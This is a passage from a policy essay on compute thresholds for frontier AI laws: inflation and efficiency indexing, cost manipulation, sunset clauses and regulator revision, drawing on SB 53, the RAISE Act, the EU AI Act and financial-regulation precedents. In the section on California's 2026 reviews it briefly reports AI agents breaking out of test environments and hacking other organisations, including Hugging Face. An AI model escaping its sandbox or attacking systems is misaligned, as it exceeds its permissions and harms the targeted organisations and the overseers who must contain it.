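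The new thresholds in the FDIC's rule matter more than the formula. The rule raised the asset threshold at which a bank needs an annual independent audit from $500 million to $1 billion. The FDIC had set the old figure in 1993, and prices have slightly more than doubled since, so the increase is a fair correction for inflation. The rule also raised the threshold at which an auditor must examine a bank's internal controls as well, from $1 billion to $5 billion. The old figure dated from 2005, and inflation since then would have justified less than $2 billion.

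At 2.5 percent inflation, indexing would have taken about 37 years to raise that second threshold from $2 billion to $5 billion. Anyone who wants to loosen a rule therefore has more to gain from arguing about the starting value than about the formula. The index then adjusts the new starting value for inflation just as it would have adjusted the old one.

Likewise, if Congress decided to index the 10^26 threshold for AI, the first argument would be over whether to start from 10^26 or from a higher number meant to restore the law's original focus on the largest models.

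### Whether developers could manipulate a cost threshold

A common objection to cost thresholds is that only the developer knows what it spent. This is true of actual spending, which can differ greatly from the cost at market prices. Scharre cites an estimate that training AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, would have cost about $35 million at Google's public cloud prices. Another estimate put Google's own cost for the final run at about $3 million.

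SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act avoided most of this problem by using market prices. A company with its own data centres couldn't claim a lower cost than one that rented chips, and an outsider could estimate the cost without seeing invoices. Market prices also deal with a problem that export controls create. Scharre estimated in 2024 that by 2027 a developer limited to older chips might pay roughly ten times as much for the same training. If the law counted actual spending, that developer would reach the threshold with about a tenth of the compute.

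Some room for manipulation remains, because cloud companies charge by the hour and not by the operation. Suppose two developers each train a model with 10^26 operations on chips that cost $2 an hour. The first achieves 60 percent of the chips' peak speed and needs $93 million worth of chip time, while the second achieves 20 percent and needs $278 million. A $100 million threshold would cover the second developer and exempt the first, though both did the same amount of training and the first is probably more skilled. A drafter could fix this by specifying a standard price per operation, which the regulator would publish each year.

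The developer could also move work out of the final training run if the law counts only that run. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act avoid this gap by also counting later training. Distillation is harder to deal with because it produces a capable model with little additional training. The $5 million condition in the first RAISE Act was meant to cover distillation, but neither state's current law has a replacement.

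This objection is weaker than it first appears. A cost threshold based on a standard price is just a compute threshold that changes once a year, and developers could manipulate it no more easily than a fixed one.

### Whether a price index exempts ever more capable models

A more serious problem is that a price index lets more capable models through each year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions, first from dollars to operations and then from operations to performance:

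performance = f_a(f_h(i))

The investment in dollars is i. The hardware function, f_h, gives the number of operations those dollars buy, and the algorithm function, f_a, gives the performance those operations produce. Both improve with time, so the same investment buys a better model each year, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. Any given level of performance also becomes cheaper, which they call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

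A price index holds the cost of reaching the threshold constant and lets performance rise, while an efficiency index holds performance constant and lets the cost fall. At Scharre's rates, a constant budget buys 5.2 times as many operations after five years, and each operation achieves as much as 141 did at the start. A developer just below a price-indexed threshold could then train a model as capable as one that would have needed 7 × 10^28 operations in the first year, about 700 times the original threshold, without having to report it.

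A fixed threshold still has most of this problem. With 10^26 operations in year five, a developer could match a first-year model trained with 1.4 × 10^28. Efficiency gains account for that 140-fold gap, and the price index widens it by a further factor of five. Critics who prefer a fixed number to a price index are therefore objecting to the smaller part of the problem.

Supporters of a price index can also reply that it keeps the law focused on the developers with the largest budgets. Pilz and colleagues argue that these developers will usually discover dangerous capabilities first, because gains in compute efficiency improve their models too (the performance effect). Overseeing them can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. Since the largest training runs have grown much faster than chip prices have fallen, these developers would stay well above a price-indexed threshold.

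That reply holds only for a time, because the access effect eventually brings the same capabilities within reach of developers with smaller budgets, and a price index exempts them permanently. Whether this is acceptable depends on what governments do in the meantime. If reports from the largest developers reveal a dangerous capability early enough for others to build defences, smaller developers may not need to report when they reach it a few years later. Pilz and colleagues expect this to work better for cybersecurity, where an advanced model can find weaknesses before attackers exploit them with weaker models, than for biology, where attackers may have a lasting advantage. The case for a price index is therefore weak in a law that is mainly about biological weapons.

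The case for an efficiency index is better, but the indexed threshold would soon cover very small developers. Even at the slow end of Scharre's range, it would fall to about 4 × 10^24 operations in five years. At the prices in the worked example, a run of that size would then cost around $1 million, which many start-ups and some university departments could afford. Lawmakers could accept such a low threshold only if a second test, such as revenue, spared small developers the heavier duties. General inflation is the right index for that second test. California and New York already have a revenue test, set at $500 million, but neither adjusts it for inflation.

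## The case for an expiry date

An indexed threshold changes without anyone having to reconsider it. A sunset clause ends the threshold, or the whole rule, on a set date unless lawmakers vote to keep it. Supporters think the deadline will make lawmakers look at the evidence. Opponents expect it to attract lobbyists, and some worry that a useful law will lapse just because Congress is busy.

### The theory of temporary laws

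The legal scholar Jacob Gersen set out the general argument in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). A permanent law is hard to pass but takes almost no effort to keep, because its opponents must find the votes to repeal it. A temporary law postpones part of that effort, because its supporters need a second majority to renew it. This is worthwhile if legislators know little at first and expect to learn more. Gersen thought there should be a presumption in favour of temporary laws when responding to newly recognised risks, because first impressions of those risks are especially likely to be wrong.

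In simplified form, a sunset is worth including if

p × b > c + q × d

Here p is the chance that the deadline prompts a correction that would not otherwise happen, and b is the benefit of that correction. On the other side, c is the cost of renewing the law, q is the chance that a law worth keeping lapses, and d is the resulting harm. Legislators can amend permanent laws too, so supporters of a sunset can count only the corrections that needed a deadline.

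Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, applied similar reasoning to finance in *Regulating in the Dark* (2012). Congress tends to pass major financial laws just after a crisis, when the public demands action and nobody yet understands what went wrong. Mistakes last because the American system gives opponents of change many chances to block it. Romano therefore wanted crisis laws to include a date for reconsideration, and wanted regulators to be able to grant exemptions in the meantime so they could experiment on a small scale. The $50 billion bank threshold of 2010 fits this account fairly well, since Congress took eight years to change it.

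Expiry dates have sometimes worked as intended. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the National Security Agency was using section 215 of the Patriot Act to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The section was due to expire on June 1, 2015, and its supporters couldn't get the Senate to renew it unchanged. It lapsed briefly, and Congress then passed a law that restored it but ended the bulk collection. But Congress had renewed the section several times before the leak, so the deadline probably would have had no effect without the new information.

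Rebecca Kysar's *The Sun Also Rises* (2006) and *Lasting Legislation* (2011) make the case against sunsets, largely from the US tax code. Congress creates many tax breaks for a year or two at a time. Each expiry gives the companies that benefit a reason to lobby and donate to campaigns, and gives legislators a reason to keep the breaks temporary. For example, Congress introduced a tax credit for research in 1981 and extended it more than a dozen times, probably without a careful review each time, before making it permanent in 2015.

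Kysar's explanation applies only partly to AI reporting. Congressional budget rules make temporary tax breaks look cheaper than permanent ones, but a reporting duty costs the Treasury little whether or not it expires. The lobbying problem does apply, and it may be worse for a duty than for a tax break. A company has to get a law passed to keep an expiring tax break, but it can escape an expiring duty by blocking its renewal.

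John Coffee made a related objection to Romano's proposal in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). Ordinary investors are numerous and badly organised, and they get political attention mainly after a crisis, whereas the financial industry is always well organised. A review five years later would therefore take place after the public had lost interest but while the industry was still paying attention. This concern and Romano's, that legislators write laws in a panic, are both plausible. Which matters more depends on what happens if the legislature does nothing.

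### Why uncertainty about AI is said to strengthen the case

AI is a newly recognised risk in Gersen's sense, and the facts behind a compute threshold change unusually fast. At the rates Scharre collected in 2024, over three years the largest training run grows about 36-fold and the compute needed for a given capability falls about 20-fold. Legislators who choose a threshold of 10^26 today are guessing about models that don't exist yet. A short expiry date lets them act on that guess without committing their successors to it.

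An expiry date also makes agreement easier, because each side gives up less. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Less than a year later, a Democrat was willing to co-sponsor a three-year limit.

But rapid change strengthens the case for an expiry date only if lawmakers learn something useful before the deadline. A sunset also doesn't correct the threshold in the meantime, so for the first three years an expiring threshold of 10^26 goes out of date as fast as a fixed one.

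Congress also recently let a law lapse that most members wanted to keep. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about cyber threats, and Congress set it to expire after ten years. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, just before a government shutdown, and Congress revived it in November with a short extension. One obstacle to a longer renewal was Senator Rand Paul, who chaired the responsible committee and objected to a federal cybersecurity agency's past work on disinformation. A sunset gives bargaining power to anyone who can delay the renewal, including people whose main grievance is about something else.

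### What would lapse under the Great American AI Act

The discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 would have renewed that cybersecurity law until 2035. It gave most of its own rules for frontier AI only three years. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives treats the main provisions as follows:

| Provision | Ends three years after enactment? |
|---|---|
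| Definition of a frontier model (10^26 operations) | No |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office in charge | Yes |
| Safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports | Yes |
| Audits by licensed outside organisations | Yes |
| Protection for whistleblowers | No |
| Ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development | Yes |

The threshold itself would therefore remain in the law as a definition, but it would trigger hardly any duties. Congress would have to pass a new law to keep the reporting duty and reconsider only the number.

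The draft left Congress little time to learn from the law before it expired. If Congress had enacted it on January 1, 2027, large developers would have had until January 2028 to publish their safety frameworks and hire auditors, and both duties would have ended in January 2030. The director of CAISI would have had to recommend updates to the definition of a frontier model by January 1, 2028, and every year after that. The first recommendations would have come before there was much to learn from, and the third would have been due on the day the law expired, so Congress would have had to rely mainly on the second.

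CAISI's legal basis would also have ended that day. If Congress missed the deadline, it would lose the office best placed to advise it on what to do next. A drafter who wants an informed decision should authorize the body that collects the evidence for longer than the rule under review.

### The return of state law

The ban on state laws makes this sunset unusual. Under the draft, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law specifically regulating the development of AI models while the ban lasted. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the draft would have turned the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal standards, which state attorneys general could help enforce.

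If Congress then let everything lapse, the three state laws, with the same 10^26 threshold, would probably come back into force unless the states had repealed them. In *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), the Supreme Court held that state insolvency laws suspended by a federal bankruptcy act revived when Congress repealed the act. The state thresholds would be three years older, because the states could not have enforced updated versions in the meantime.

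In the third year, developers would therefore have stood to lose protection from new state laws, and supporters of regulation would have stood to lose the federal audits, which go further than anything in California's law. That would have given both sides more reason to renew than most sunsets do. But each provision has a separate expiry clause, so Congress could renew the ban on state laws and let the duties lapse, or the reverse.

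Trahan's office gave a reason only for the sunset on preemption (the federal override of state law), describing that sunset as "forcing Congress to remain engaged on this issue." The duties may have the same limit simply to match. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* reports that the House Democrats' commission on AI rejected the draft as a basis for discussion, and that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation attacked even a temporary ban.

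Critics disagreed about whether three years was too long or too short. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worried most that Congress would build a complex system of audits and licences and then expose it to "volatile political winds" almost at once. Companies also have less reason to invest in compliance if they expect the rules to disappear. State legislators complained that three years was too long. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," said Doug Fiefia, a Republican from Utah (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Fiefia was one of 203 state lawmakers who signed a letter against the freeze in June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

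These complaints are compatible because they concern different provisions. Three years is short for an auditing system that takes a year to start, but long for a ban on responding to new risks. The draft used one period for both, and a better version would probably let the preemption lapse first.

### The sunset's disappearance

The sponsors seem to have dropped the three-year limit when they moved the frontier rules into the FRONTIER Act in July. The summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no end date for the duties or the preemption. The preemption is narrower than before, though, and covers only new state obligations on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports.

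That bill keeps expiry dates only for emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90. The Secretary could renew a final order only by finding again that the danger existed. Expiry dates make sense here because an emergency order is severe and the facts behind it can change within weeks.

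In November Trahan outlined a different compromise, which would preserve state laws that protect the public more strongly than the federal law does. If states can always go further, they have less need for a date on which their powers return. Neither chamber had voted on any version by the end of the month. Rebecca Kern, a reporter quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), said Democrats could push for stronger safeguards next year instead of accepting concessions made in this Congress. A federal sunset for AI reporting was therefore no closer to becoming law in December 2026 than in June.

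### Pension funds and the clearing deadline

Financial regulators have used expiry dates often enough to show what happens when one arrives. In 2012 an EU regulation known as EMIR required banks and funds to clear many derivatives, which means putting a clearing house between the two sides so that neither depends on the other's solvency. Clearing houses collect each day's losses in cash, but pension funds keep most of their money in bonds and shares. To cover losses, they would have to hold more cash and accept lower returns, or sell bonds at short notice.

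EMIR therefore exempted pension funds for three years. In that time, clearing houses were supposed to develop a way of accepting bonds instead of cash. They didn't, and the end date moved repeatedly:

| When | Decision | New end date |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | EMIR creates the exemption | August 2015 |
| 2015 | European Commission extends it | August 2017 |
| 2016 | Commission extends it again | August 2018 |
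| 2019 | New EU law restores it after a gap | June 2021 |
| 2021 | Commission extends it | June 2022 |
| 2022 | Commission uses its last extension | June 2023 |
| 2023 | EU lets it end | – |
| 2023 | UK, now outside the EU, extends its own version | June 2025 |
| 2025 | UK removes the end date | None |

When pension funds' exemption under EMIR expired in August 2018, they carried on much as before. The Commission had used both of the extensions EMIR allowed, and the EU's legislators hadn't finished a new law. But the EU's markets authority, ESMA, told national supervisors that it did not expect them to prioritise enforcement against pension funds, and the new law covered the gap retroactively when it arrived ten months later.

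In June 2023 the Commission again had no extensions left, and this time the exemption ended. Clearing houses still didn't generally accept bonds to cover daily losses, but ESMA had concluded that the funds were ready enough because more of them had arranged access to clearing and could borrow cash against their bonds. After Brexit, the EU's decision also no longer covered the UK's large pension sector.

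The UK started from the same rule and the same date but made the exemption permanent. Its government had reason to be cautious, because a sudden fall in UK government bond prices in September 2022 had left many pension funds urgently needing cash to meet demands for collateral, and the Bank of England had to buy bonds to calm the market. The deadline did eventually make both governments decide, but the EU took eight years longer than planned and the UK ten, and they reached opposite conclusions.

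### The margin thresholds that did fall

Rules on derivatives that don't go through a clearing house had a better record. In 2013 two international groups of regulators, the Basel Committee and IOSCO, agreed that the parties to such contracts should exchange initial margin, which is collateral that covers one side's potential losses if the other defaults. The duty would start with firms whose contracts had an average notional value above €3 trillion, and the threshold would then fall in steps to €8 billion.

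| Threshold | Date set in 2013 | Date it took effect internationally |
|---|---|---|
| €3 trillion | December 2015 | September 2016 |
| €2.25 trillion | December 2016 | September 2017 |
| €1.5 trillion | December 2017 | September 2018 |
| €0.75 trillion | December 2018 | September 2019 |
| €50 billion | Not planned | September 2021 |
| €8 billion | December 2019 | September 2022 |

The regulators delayed the schedule three times. In 2015 they moved every step back by nine months. In 2019 they worried about the drop from €750 billion to €8 billion, which ISDA had estimated would bring in about 1,100 more firms. They therefore added the step at €50 billion and gave the smallest firms another year. During the pandemic they delayed the last two steps by a further year. Even so, the final threshold took effect less than three years late and at the value regulators had chosen in 2013.

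A reporting rule for AI could use the same method to raise or lower its threshold. The regulators changed the dates and the size of the steps but kept the final target.

### What separated the two cases

The fallback value doesn't explain the difference, because in both cases the stricter rule would apply if nobody acted. A strict fallback evidently doesn't guarantee a strict outcome, since the US threshold for swap dealers also had one, and the CFTC extended the looser level twice and then kept it.

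The clearing and margin rules imposed costs on different people. Pension funds could say, with some justification, that retired workers would pay for the clearing rule, and governments in countries with large funds took their side. The last steps of the margin rules mostly affected smaller banks, hedge funds and other asset managers. They also affected some pension funds, so this can't be the whole explanation. Regulators had also made the margin rules cheaper for small users. Two firms did not have to exchange initial margin until the amount due between them passed €50 million, and in 2019 regulators confirmed that firms below that level didn't need all the paperwork in place.

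The most important difference was probably that the solution promised for the margin rules arrived. The rules needed a common way to calculate the collateral, and ISDA had a standard model ready for the first step in 2016. Firms could also post bonds as initial margin, so they avoided the problem that held up clearing for pension funds. The funds' deadline depended on clearing houses solving a difficult problem, but the clearing houses didn't bear the consequences if they failed.

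The staged schedule also helped. By 2019 the largest dealers had complied, and custodians and software firms had built services that smaller firms could buy. Each completed stage made the next deadline more believable. The pension exemption had no intermediate stages, so at every deadline officials had to either apply the whole rule or postpone it. Two cases are too few to prove which of these factors mattered most, but they suggest that setting a date is not enough by itself.

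### Three kinds of fallback

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal explained why the fallback matters. In their model, one person decides which proposal goes to a vote, and the voters can only accept it or take the fallback. The worse the fallback is for the voters, the more the proposer can get.

Suppose a law with a threshold of 10^26 is about to expire. The lawmaker with the deciding vote still prefers 10^26 but will accept any number at least as close to it, in powers of ten, as the fallback. If the fallback is no rule at all, this lawmaker will accept anything from 10^24 to 10^28.

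| If nobody acts | Result if the proposer wants 10^28 | Result if the proposer wants 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold stays at 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Threshold falls to 10^25 | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Threshold rises to 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^25 |
| Duty lapses | 10^28 | 10^24 |

An expiry date therefore gives power to whoever controls the proposal, and the effect is largest when the whole duty lapses. In the second row, surprisingly, a fallback that is stricter than the deciding lawmaker wants can produce a looser threshold than the original, because that lawmaker finds 10^27 no worse than 10^25. In real legislatures, several people can block a bill, which gives a second kind of power to anyone who prefers the fallback, since they can get it by causing delay.

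If the reporting duty expires unless legislators renew it, delay helps the companies that have to report. One friendly committee chair or a crowded legislative calendar is enough to block renewal. Supporters of the law may then have to accept a higher threshold or weaker duties to save any of it. Coffee's warning fits this design best. The Great American AI Act draft avoided the worst of this problem only because state laws would probably have come back into force.

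If the threshold reverts to a stricter value, it falls to the companies that would newly come under the rule to ask publicly for an extension and give reasons, as swap firms and pension funds did. The regulator at least has to produce an argument. But if officials think the stricter value is unreasonable, they will keep postponing it, and everyone will come to expect that.

If the threshold reverts to a looser value, supporters of the stricter one have to justify it again at each expiry. When one of FinCEN's temporary orders for cash businesses near the Mexican border ends, for example, the reporting threshold goes back from $1,000 to $10,000. This design suits an exceptional burden that officials should have to keep defending. For frontier AI, it would be less damaging than a complete lapse, since the largest developers would still report. But the regulator would stop receiving reports on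 models just below the new threshold.

Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would put the expiry date on a company's permission to operate instead of on the law. AI companies would need a federal charter, renewed every ten years. A company that wanted to keep operating would have a strong reason to get its renewal decided on time. This would give the government a great deal of power over companies, which would be hard to justify for a duty that only requires them to file reports.

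For a reporting threshold, the stricter fallback is the most promising of the three, provided drafters choose a value that officials would allow to take effect. A drop from 10^26 to 10^25 might look as abrupt as the original last step of the margin rules. A first drop to 3 × 10^25, with a single one-year extension allowed, would be easier to enforce and harder to postpone indefinitely.

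## The case for letting a regulator revise the number

A regulator with power over a threshold can, at least in principle, change it whenever the evidence changes, whereas an expiry date makes a legislature reconsider it on a day chosen years in advance. The European Commission already has this power over the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. California considered giving its Attorney General a similar power, but only asked another department for annual advice.

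### Speed and expertise

Changing a number by statute is slow even when everyone cooperates. California's Department of Technology must send its first recommendations on SB 53 by January 1, 2027. If the Legislature agreed and passed a bill that year, the new threshold would normally take effect in January 2028, based on the timetable for California laws in Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. An urgent bill can take effect at once, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. At the rates Scharre collected in 2024, the largest training run would more than triple in size during that year, and the compute needed for a given capability would fall by almost two-thirds.

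The Commission could act within months. Under the AI Act, a delegated act takes effect unless a majority in the European Parliament or among the member states' governments in the Council objects within three months, a period that either body can extend by another three. Drafting and consultation take additional time, but the Commission doesn't need to assemble a majority in favour of the change.

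Bommasani and colleagues wanted thresholds to be "flexible and readily updated to avoid ossification," and wanted lawmakers to provide a way to replace the measure itself. Developers increasingly spend compute on running a model after training, and they train models on the outputs of other models, so a count of training operations may become a worse measure of a model's abilities. A regulator with technical staff could try a new measure alongside the old one before switching, while a legislature would have to reopen the definition and everything that depends on it.

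Many commenters on a draft of that report agreed that thresholds couldn't be static, but they disagreed about whether compute was a useful measure at all. Some also doubted that California's government had enough technical expertise to regulate AI.

Maldonado would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities, in consultation with companies, and update it regularly. A single federal definition would also keep state laws from diverging. But developers would lose the early notice that a compute threshold gives them.

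Uncertainty about AI is a reason to let a regulator revise the number, as well as a reason for expiry dates. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that regulates AI too early may entrench a bad policy, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. Choosing a number early is less risky if a regulator can correct it later.

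### Authority and the courts

A number set by a regulator has somewhat less legitimacy than one the legislature votes on. The legal risk depends mostly on how clearly the legislature gives the regulator the power to set it.

Congress may let an agency make rules if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide them. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court applied this test to a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. Congress lets the Federal Communications Commission decide how much to collect from phone companies, and the challengers argued that Congress should have set a rate or a cap. The Court rejected this argument 6–3, because the statute specified what the money was for and let the agency collect only enough for that purpose. If Congress can let an agency set the size of a multibillion-dollar levy, it can almost certainly let one set the threshold for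 filing a report.

An agency that interpreted an old law broadly to cover AI would have a weaker legal case. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required agencies to have clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance.

California's courts also allow fairly broad delegation. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968), the state's Supreme Court upheld a proposal in the city of Alhambra to tie firefighters' pay to what Los Angeles paid, which would in effect let officials elsewhere set the figure. The court held that lawmakers must settle the basic policy and give adequate direction but can leave the details to others. On that reasoning, the Legislature could let a department revise the 10^26 threshold or could tie it to a federal one.

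The more practical legal problem is that an agency, unlike a legislature, has to justify its number. A court can strike down a regulation if the agency ignored important evidence or gave poor reasons. When the Commerce Department proposed to keep the 10^26 threshold in 2024, it offered no calculation, and that omission would have been an obvious target for a lawsuit if the rule had become final.

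Having to give reasons probably leads agencies to choose better numbers, but it also slows them down. Administrative lawyers have called this "ossification" since at least 1992, when Thomas McGarity described how agencies that expect to be sued spend years preparing each rule and then avoid reopening it. A threshold moved from a statute to an agency may therefore still be hard to change, though for different reasons.

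A legislature can keep some control after it delegates. The AI Act gives the Commission the power to revise the threshold for five years from August 2024. The power then renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects, and either can revoke it at any time. A US law could similarly let an agency move the threshold between 10^25 and 10^27 and require a legislative vote for anything beyond that, so that the agency could correct the number without changing the law's basic reach.

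### Lobbying and the supply of experts

Critics of delegation also expect companies to win over the regulator, partly because it depends on them for information. Ziosi says that frontier developers hold much of the relevant technical expertise, which is one reason SB 53 leaves them to design their own safety practices. A regulator deciding whether 10^26 was still the right threshold would have to ask the same developers how much compute they use and what they gain from it.

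Independent experts are scarce too. By the time *Trust but Verify* appeared in November 2026, one of its contributors had moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. These moves suggest that the state and the companies it regulates recruit from the same small group of people, though they are not evidence of bias in the contributors' work.

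Governments can also apply pressure. France and Germany pushed the Commission to raise the EU threshold to ease the burden on local firms, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Others supported a revision for different reasons, including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher best known in this debate for warning about catastrophic risks. People with very different aims can therefore support a revision, and an official could present a favour to industry as a technical update.

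### The Commission's unused power

Article 51 lets the Commission change the threshold and also place a particular model in the systemic-risk category, even if its training compute doesn't exceed 10^25 operations. According to the text on the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The criteria include the model's size, its results on capability tests and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. The Commission can therefore deal separately with a worrying model that the threshold misses, while California has no equivalent power.

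The instruction on when to amend the threshold is surprisingly open-ended. The Commission must take account of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" so that the threshold reflects the state of the art, according to the copy of the article published by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower a compute threshold. But if "state of the art" means the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as those models grow. The Commission could cite the same sentence to raise or lower the threshold, so the EU's legislators left it to choose whether to cover dangerous models or only the leading ones.

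In July 2025, the European Commission planned to brief member states at a September 18 meeting about updating the threshold. It wanted to keep the update separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law because it could make the change alone. By April 2026 it still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and governments had asked for one and observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

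That July, the EU amended the AI Act for the first time. The amendment postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but left the rules for general-purpose models on their original timetable, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The threshold stayed at 10^25, and by early December 2026 there was no public sign that the Commission had adopted or formally proposed a delegated act to change it.

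One possible reason for the delay is that the other powers in Article 51 make a revision less urgent. Another is that the Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models in August 2026, and raising the threshold just before then would have released some developers from duties they had already prepared for.

A court could in theory force the Commission to act. A 2012 EU law on biocides, which include disinfectants and pest-control products, required the Commission to adopt delegated acts setting criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals by December 2013. It missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and in 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in 2017. Article 51 sets no such deadline and requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary," so a government suing over the AI threshold would have to prove that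 an amendment was plainly necessary. France and Germany might disagree with other governments about what was necessary.

### How California's Attorney General lost the power

As of July 2025, SB 53 would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a "large developer" by regulation, according to an analysis from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators removed that power in amendments dated September 5. The committee's analysis for a September 11 hearing lists the removal among the changes made "to address opposition concerns."

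The Legislature made several other concessions at about the same time. It dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless it was amended. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection does not record which of them objected to the Attorney General's power, or why.

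There were decent arguments for taking the power to decide whom SB 53 covered away from the Attorney General. The Attorney General enforces the law in court and would have been deciding whom it covered as well as whom to sue. The office is also staffed mainly by lawyers, who have no particular knowledge of how developers train models. But the replacement, the Department of Technology, isn't an obvious expert body either, since its usual work is to approve and oversee the state's own IT projects. If lack of expertise had been the main concern, the Legislature could have created a specialist board, as SB 1047 would have done. That board would have had to approve a state agency's annual changes to the definition of a covered model. The agency would also have set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuned models, according to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure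 Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*.

The four powers differ a good deal in strength:

| Body and law | Power over the compute threshold | When it must act | Who else has a say |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, AI Act | Can raise or lower it | "When necessary" | Parliament or Council can block a change |
| State agency, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Could have raised or lowered it | Every year from 2027 | A new board would have had to approve |
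| Department of Technology, SB 53 | Can only recommend a change | Every year from 2027 | Legislature must pass a law |
| Under Secretary of Commerce, FRONTIER Act (not passed) | Could only raise it | Decision at least every two years | Congress could legislate |

Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide to SB 53, nevertheless calls the law "designed to evolve" because of the annual recommendations. That description is optimistic because the Department, though it has the firmest deadline of the bodies that now have a role, has no power to change anything.

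The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a draft ballot initiative published by the California Attorney General, uses 10^26 operations as one of several tests of a company's size and would let a new commission adjust the figure by regulation. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), reviewing what appears to be the same measure, says the commission would also define how capable a company's AI systems must be before the law applies. The initiative would delegate far more power than the provision SB 53's opponents removed, because the commission would regulate companies as well as decide which ones the law covers.

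### California's two reviews in 2026

California ran two reviews of its frontier AI rules in 2026. SB 53 requires one of them, an annual review of definitions. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the other in September, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems.

The California Department of Technology, which is responsible for the review under SB 53, published a form for comments on the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It considered only responses that arrived before June 1, 2026. Its page quotes the current definition, with its threshold of 10^26 operations, and proposes no replacement. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list of reports that agencies owe the Legislature, showed no filing in August. In early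 December, a few weeks before the deadline, there was still no public sign of one. The list has a due date for every year until 2039.

Even an annual review can start from information that is more than half a year old, because comments close months before the report is due. OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, too late for anyone to discuss the attack in a submission. At the growth rate Scharre reported, the largest training run will also have doubled in size between the closing date and the day the report is due. The Department may consider newer evidence itself, and must assess "recent evidence and developments" under the California Business and Professions Code.

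Newsom's order also asked the Government Operations Agency and the Office of Emergency Services for recommendations by November 16 on outside evaluation, a "kill switch" for dangerous systems and wider incident reporting (Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026)). Four outside experts advised on the resulting 85-page report, which Newsom presented in Washington on November 18 as "a template" for federal rules (Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026)).

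The recommendations mostly concern what developers must do. The state would set minimum safety standards, license independent auditors and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical incident. Neither the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) nor CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists a change to the 10^26 threshold among the main proposals. Summaries can leave out a change to a definition, so this is only weak evidence that the report would keep the threshold.

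The summaries also differ on whom the new standards would cover. The governor's announcement refers to standards for "all AI companies," while Wiblin describes them as binding on every large frontier company. This matters because the new duties are much heavier than those in SB 53. A start-up just over the threshold of 10^26 operations can publish a transparency report fairly cheaply, but continuous outside auditing could cost it a great deal. Adopting the plan would give legislators a stronger reason to revisit the threshold and companies a stronger reason to lobby over it.

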